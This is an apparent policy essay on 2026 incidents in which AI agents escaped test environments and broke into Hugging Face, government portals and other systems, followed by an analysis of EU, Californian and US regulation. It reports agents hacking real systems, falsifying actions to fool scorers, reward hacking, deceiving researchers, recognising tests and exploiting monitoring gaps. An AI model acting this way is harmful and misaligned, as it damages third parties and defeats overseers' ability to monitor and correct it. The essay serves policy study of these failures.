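Hugging Face noticed the agents' intrusion before the company testing them did. It cut off their access on 13 July, two days after they reached its production systems, according to the timeline that Philipp Dubach relays on his website. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was.

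OpenAI announced its responsibility another week later, on 21 July. Its staff had found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating the alert about their own systems, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a small amount of private test data into a public dataset. One agent changed some of Hugging Face's source code and proposed adding it to the main version, but the change never reached the live service. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

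That is little harm for an attack with this much access, and it may be partly because the agents showed restraint. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with the same access could have deleted the data or demanded a ransom. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source, and it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

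### Other companies and other outsiders

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also admitted that their models got into real computer systems during tests. The companies blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Meta's model, which an outside testing firm had accidentally given internet access, exploited a weakness in another company's service and changed that company's internal systems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported Anthropic's fourth case on 10 September. A misconfigured test is a more ordinary failure than an escape and easier to prevent, but the difference matters little to the company whose systems are entered.

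OpenAI found many more cases when it reviewed its own records. On 18 June, an agent assigned to research government health spending entered an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and then three more government systems. It opened non-public files but no patient records, as The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports. The Australian government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell it. By comparison, the operator of a driverless taxi in the United States has five days to report a serious crash.

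The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits that readers never saw. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). In another case, agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and put them on public hosting sites. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that OpenAI could not warn the users because it had removed the information linking the images to their accounts. The harm was small but cannot be repaired, partly because of a measure meant to protect privacy.

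By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was still working through about 50 petabytes of data, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI said Hugging Face was the most severe case it had found so far.

In its own safety tests, AISI found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without permission in 10 of 122 runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the change. As at OpenAI, some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set.

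### Harm before the point of sale

A rule that applies at the point of sale can work for cars, but it would have missed the Hugging Face intrusion completely. Korzekwa had warned in 2023 about this kind of harm, which happens before there is any product. OpenAI was not selling the research model and did not plan to. It was selling GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents using that model in the attack had their usual safeguards off, so inspecting the commercial version would have revealed little about them. The victims were also not involved as OpenAI's customers.

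Car testing offers a closer parallel. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona, when Uber had no driverless service to sell. States such as California require permits both to test driverless cars on public roads and to run them commercially. Similar rules for AI would set conditions on dangerous tests, such as how well a company must isolate them and who must be able to stop them. But it is hard to know which tests need these conditions. Uber knew its car was on a public road, whereas OpenAI believed its agents could not reach the outside world, and some of the trouble began with routine training tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet.

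The problem is also spreading beyond the large laboratories. In October 2026, an independent researcher was testing an AI hacking tool when it broke into WorkOS, an American software company, and copied customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the first confirmed access was on 25 October and that an employee noticed unusually heavy use five days later, after the copying had finished. The researcher came forward, said it was an accident and deleted the data. A permit system designed for a handful of AI companies would not have covered the researcher.

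### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's first response was quick once it knew what had happened. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, had locked away the research model's weights by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, which was in effect a complete recall.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Under its tightened rules, monitors must read the written reasoning in every training run or test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can establish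 within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

The second pause came a month later. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, apparently the same day. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead connected the pause to earlier incidents involving government websites. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports, and the models no longer had access to the live internet.

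During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, sometimes through flaws in widely used software that nobody had recognised as dangerous. OpenAI fixed what they found and said that no remaining route was easy for an agent to use while hiding from its monitors. The exercise was worth doing, but it showed that the environment still had serious weaknesses two months after the July intrusion, even after a pause that OpenAI had used to strengthen it.

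In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, as a shortfall in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how the model told users about its work. On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By December OpenAI was also training its most capable models again.

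### How much the companies learned

Supporters of the car path can point to OpenAI's response. Carmakers resisted crash researchers' findings for about 15 years, while OpenAI published a detailed account of its own failure within six weeks and stopped profitable work twice. The September escape gives some evidence that the changes helped. In the spring and summer, an effective response came eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. In September it seems to have taken a day, and OpenAI says it contained the incident.

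The long list of incidents also makes the record after July look worse than it was. The Medicare and Wikimedia cases came to light in the autumn but happened in May and June, before OpenAI had changed anything. A company that searches its records will find old incidents, which is a reason to want more searches. The only clear repeat at OpenAI after the first pause was in September.

Still, that repeat happened within weeks of a major security overhaul, and the cause was an ordinary configuration error. One company's lesson also didn't reach everyone else in time, since the WorkOS intrusion came three months after the one at Hugging Face and followed a similar course. After a crash, a carmaker can fix the part that failed, but OpenAI has to fix its defences against models that keep getting better at finding new holes.

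The bigger weakness is that OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. It had good reasons to be careful in 2026, because the press and governments were watching and a victim had gone to the police. A company short of money, or one whose rival was about to release a better model, might decide differently. Musk made this point about shareholders in 2017, and OpenAI's two pauses don't refute it, because neither lasted long enough for the company to lose its position.

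Outsiders could check only part of what happened. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. But they did not examine the earlier training incidents or the planned repairs, and they agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The NTSB, by contrast, can investigate a Waymo crash without negotiating what it may publish. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour by AI agents to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedy addresses them.

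In a later review, reported on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that they had not verified the fixes.

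Time may also be short. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, in early 2027 anyone will be able to download models as capable as those in the July test.

### Why OpenAI did not see it coming

OpenAI had trained the research model and had all its parameters, but did not know it would behave like this. The explanation came later, from millions of old transcripts. During training, some agents had been rewarded for completing tasks improperly, such as by copying a hidden answer, and the rewards strengthened the habit. As training went on, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, as did serious cases of agents sharing information they should not have had. Nobody had asked for this behavior or could have detected it by examining the weights.

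Although the agents were opaque, investigators could still work out a good deal from their behaviour, as they can after an air crash. They could do so only because the agents had left a readable record of their actions and their written reasoning. Both parts of that record are less dependable than they seem.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some actions, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In every case they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, and the outside researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

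The agents did not seem to tamper with their written reasoning, so the investigators could tell what they were trying to do. One agent wrote about whether anyone was recording its thoughts. OpenAI now relies heavily on reading such text, yet its *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that written reasoning had become a less dependable guide. The July transcripts show that it is still useful, but a monitor that reads it can only catch plans that the model writes down.

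A related weakness of testing a model before release is that the model may recognise the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained two models to consider a set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding important information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

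This result is less reassuring because the models often wrote that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected they were being watched, but it is hard to say how much. The scenarios were also artificial, and counting written remarks probably misses some cases, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. None of this shows that the models behaved badly outside the tests.

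In July, recognising the test made the agents behave worse. They knew they were in ExploitGym, and some had read the paper describing it. That knowledge led them to spend days attacking a real company to satisfy a scorer. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a model that knows it is being tested will look safer than it is, only that the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

The same caution applies to one of OpenAI's more reassuring findings. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack systems outside their task. It found that such attacks could happen over 100 times less often with the instructions and controls that its products use. This is good evidence that the safeguards have some effect, but the result is preliminary and comes from a test that OpenAI designed itself.

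### Volkswagen's emissions software

Cars have had this problem too. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. They published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software change that did not fix the problem, then admitted the truth to regulators in September 2015.

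Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the deception, so investigators could look for the instructions in the software, ask who wrote them and prosecute the people responsible. When a model behaves differently under test, there may be no such instructions and nobody to blame, because training can produce the behaviour without anyone intending it. The threat of prison for executives would have discouraged Volkswagen, but it would do much less to prevent a fault that executives do not know about, although it might persuade them to look harder.

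Measuring the product in ordinary use, the remedy that worked on Volkswagen, is still the most promising one for AI. The university researchers needed only a car and some instruments, and could test the car without Volkswagen's help. But an AI company holds the records of what its agents do, and nobody outside can observe a model that it uses only internally. Hugging Face could collect its own evidence about OpenAI's agents only because the agents had broken into its servers.

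## Laws written before the harm, in Europe and the United States

Two laws already covered OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act had imposed duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 had done so since January 2026. Neither law set conditions for isolating a dangerous test or made an official responsible for approving one. Even so, they are the main alternative so far to the path cars took, because legislators wrote them before AI had caused the large-scale harm they are meant to prevent.

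### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Its drafters sorted AI systems by intended use. They proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and to treat others, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker would have to manage its risks, document how it works and allow for human oversight. Most other systems would be subject to few requirements or none.

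ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or screen a job application. The 2021 draft would have put most duties on the company that turned the model into a hiring tool, even though that company could not see how OpenAI had trained it. The European Parliament and the member governments, which pass EU laws jointly, therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding duties for developers of such models, partly to protect their own AI companies. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

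Every provider of a general-purpose model must now document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists hacking and loss of control among those risks. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold and can change the threshold without new legislation.

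The drafters of the EU's 2021 bill did not foresee products like ChatGPT, but they anticipated their uses fairly well. People still worry about unfair decisions by software in hiring, credit, education and policing. This fits the finding in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that control works best when a new technology does a familiar kind of harm. The EU was also lucky that ChatGPT arrived while the bill was still under negotiation, so legislators could add a chapter instead of amending a finished law.

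### Standards that were not ready

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay in September 2025. On 8 July 2026, 25 days before the first deadline, the EU postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

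The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the reasons in its preamble: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for supervision.

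American car regulators met a much tighter deadline in 1967 because they could start from existing standards. European standards bodies had far less to copy, since no settled test existed for whether a hiring program is accurate and fair enough. A legislature that writes a duty in advance can't count on having a way to measure compliance by the time the duty applies.

Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models late, but those rules took effect before the high-risk rules that the Commission drafted first. One reason is that a single office in Brussels supervises the fairly small number of model developers, whereas the high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries and standards for many kinds of product.

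Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready, so companies should not plan on another extension. But the old dates were also fixed, and they were extended. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from most of the duties unless their makers significantly change the design, just as American crash standards exempted old cars. This exemption gives developers some reason to launch before December 2027.

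### A ban that followed the harm

Part of the AI Act was written after the harm, as car safety laws were. The 2024 version did not ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. "Nudification" apps then spread, and the Omnibus added a ban on them and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the EU adopted it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

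An image generator can break the ban even if its maker never intended it to produce such images. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban applies if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes, and if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ability to produce the images is not enough by itself. Like a crash standard, the rule requires a result and lets the maker choose how to achieve it, so it should still apply when the technology changes.

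It is much vaguer than a crash standard, though, because nobody has specified how to test for "adequate". The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, but it is taking comments on them until January 2027, a month after the ban took effect.

The Act did not prevent this harm, but it probably sped up the response. The EU already had a list of banned practices, a duty to review it, and a scale of fines. Legislators only had to add and define two entries, which is much less work than setting up a regulator.

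### Whether the Act covers a test

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

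The Office used its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about six weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and adds that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In other requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

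On 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Providers have to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said the two companies had done so. But she admitted that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, and OpenAI's long search through its own records suggests she was right.

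It is unclear whether the Act covers the intrusions, since it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

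On this reading, the Act requires a developer to contain a test only after containment has failed. The threat of a fine might make developers more careful, but it would work more like liability than like a rule set in advance. The exemption fits the research model better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when OpenAI used it in the same test. Korzekwa's objection that product rules begin too late therefore applies to much of the world's most ambitious AI law. The EU could fix this by setting conditions for dangerous tests, but it would first have to define which tests are dangerous.

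### California's veto and the laws that followed

In 2024, California tried a stricter approach than the EU's with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out large models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

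His objection was fair, and the bill's threshold had a second flaw. The bill covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of that much training would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would have stopped covering models of that size as they became cheaper to build. An earlier draft had also covered models likely to perform as well as the largest ones, but legislators had removed that clause under political pressure.

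After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their advice became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure. New York also narrowed its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

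| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the training compute's cost, 30% for repeat violations | Never |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
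| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) add in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. An auditor could establish whether a company follows its published framework, which the company's own reports can't do. Neither arrangement was operating by early December 2026.

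The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing, and larger fines for more expensive models.

Even a disclosure law requires legislators to anticipate which incidents it should cover. California's SB 53 applies to models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU's Act may not. The legislators were right to worry about loss of control, but they seem to have expected it to involve casualties. The version they passed in 2025 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk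 of catastrophe. The July agents might meet that definition, though lawyers could dispute it at length.

### Federal action without a federal law

The US government has no AI statute comparable to the 1966 car safety Act, so in 2026 it improvised. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Congress had created those controls to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

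The episode weakens the claim that governments are always too slow for AI. A hosted model can be withdrawn very quickly when an official has the power to order it. But the government had no published standard for how dangerous a model had to be to warrant an order, so another developer could not have known what would trigger or end one. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

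In September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It has no equivalent of the government tests and recall orders that back up American carmakers' self-certification.

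Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a stronger form of self-regulation, modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that the stockbrokers' body works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency. They want Congress to create an agency for AI and the technology markets around it. Starting with legislation seems sounder, because an industry body without legal backing can be useful while its members agree with it but has little power over a company that wants to leave.

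Several bills would replace these arrangements, but none had become law by early December 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would require independent audits and incident reports. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) quotes it.
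- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

The FRONTIER Act's power over internal use matters because it could have applied to the July test if the commerce secretary had known about the test in time. The main dispute is over state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier House draft would have overridden state rules for three years. In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with one Republican, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. She may go ahead without her co-author, according to *November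 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which improves her version's prospects, but Trump can still veto it.

### Dividing the delay by the doubling time

Musk, Amodei and the California report all argue that AI moves faster than legislation. A simple way to test this is to divide the time a rule takes by the time AI takes to double on some measure. The best-known such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Over METR's full series, which begins in 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196.5 days.

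The AI Act's main high-risk duties will apply 2,416 days after the Commission proposed them, if the date holds:

2,416 ÷ 196.5 ≈ 12.3 doublings, and 2^12.3 ≈ 5,000.

If the trend held throughout that period, the tasks models can handle would be about 5,000 times as long at the end as at the beginning. The same calculation can be done for the seat belt, from Volvo's three-point design in 1959 to the federal rule of 1968. The last two rows of the table use a doubling time of four months, which is closer to recent estimates.

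| Delay | Length | Doubling time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, proposal to main high-risk duties | 2,416 days | 196.5 days | 12.3 | About 5,000 times |
| Seat belt, Volvo to federal rule | About 3,290 days | 196.5 days | 16.7 | About 110,000 times |
| A statute that takes two years | 24 months | 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| The proposed three-year freeze on state laws | 36 months | 4 months | 9 | 512 times |

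A fairly quick law realistically takes two years. California's legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and SB 53 took effect just under 23 months later. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes the federal freeze, made the same point as the last row when he said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

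A model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as likely to cause a disaster, because a time horizon does not measure danger. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the trend may not carry over to other kinds of work. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If models start with a one-hour horizon, six doublings bring them to 64 hours, four times that limit, so the later doublings in the table are extrapolations that nobody can check yet.

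The calculation also leaves out what the rule requires. The 1959 seat belt still worked in 1968 because crashes put the same kinds of force on a driver's body, so the nine-year delay led to deaths but did not make the belt obsolete. A duty to report incidents should likewise remain useful after six doublings. A safety test designed for models that can work for an hour probably would not, and a fixed computing threshold might not either. The speed premise is therefore a strong argument against detailed technical rules but a much weaker one against rules about reporting, auditing and responsibility.

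Some of the delay is also a choice. The EU took 1,198 days to turn the proposal into a law in force, and the main high-risk duties will apply 1,218 days after that. Companies and regulators asked for the second period so they could prepare. In the United States, binding crash standards came about 16 months after the 1966 Act. If the EU's high-risk duties had followed its law as quickly, they would have applied two years earlier, after a total of about 8.6 doublings, which is still a large number.

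### The objections to early rules

The main objection to early rules is that legislators will regulate the wrong thing, and both the AI Act and SB 1047 lend it support. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks nobody knows enough yet to write good mandates. "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," he writes in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026). He would offer incentives first, such as tax credits for safety research and preference in government contracts for systems with verified safety. These incentives could produce the methods that a later law would require.

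He notes that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, and says the team received only 1% to 2%. A subsidy might have led the company to give it more. He also cites an American workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about half their industry's average, but this is weak evidence, since safe companies are the most likely to join. Rewards also don't influence a company that doesn't want them. They could be combined with a duty to disclose, which lawmakers can impose while knowing less about the remedy.

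The evidence on what early rules cost is poor. In 2021 the Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the price in total. The Omnibus describes the burden as "heavier than expected" but gives no new figure. It also softens a duty to train staff to use AI, because the original version burdened small companies too heavily. In this case the critics of early rules were right, and the EU partly accepted their argument.

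The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. About 94% of the figure is therefore a forecast of economic growth, and it is almost no help in estimating what a company pays to comply.

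The trade group's president, Matt Schruers, has a better argument about differences between state laws. American states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025. A small company that sells nationwide may have to work out which of them apply and how each defines "AI", and Schruers warns that some services may leave the states with the most difficult rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act add little to this problem, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But that threshold could exempt a small developer with a dangerous model, which is close to the objection Newsom raised in 2024. So far, legislators have mostly accepted that risk to spare small companies.

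Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. In the autumn of 2026, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with legislators. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, it would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It also set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted the government would ever do so. Amodei had publicly called for a stronger regulator, and Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Incumbents can gain from rules that keep rivals out, and from weak federal rules that displace stronger state ones. Letting a public body choose the auditors would reduce both problems, though that body would need staff who understand the models.

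Early rules can also delay benefits, which is a loss by Arrow and Fisher's reasoning as well as Altman's. These laws have probably delayed little so far, because none of them requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, and the EU has postponed the duties most likely to hold up products such as medical devices. That also makes these laws a weak test of how well strict early rules would work.

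Legislators can limit the damage from a bad early rule by planning to revise it. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, and the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold. Either law may soon need revision, since the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 falls below both laws' thresholds on Epoch's estimate. The EU could still designate such a model on other grounds, but California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to cover it. Revision can also weaken protection. The regulation that banned nudification apps also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by at least a year.
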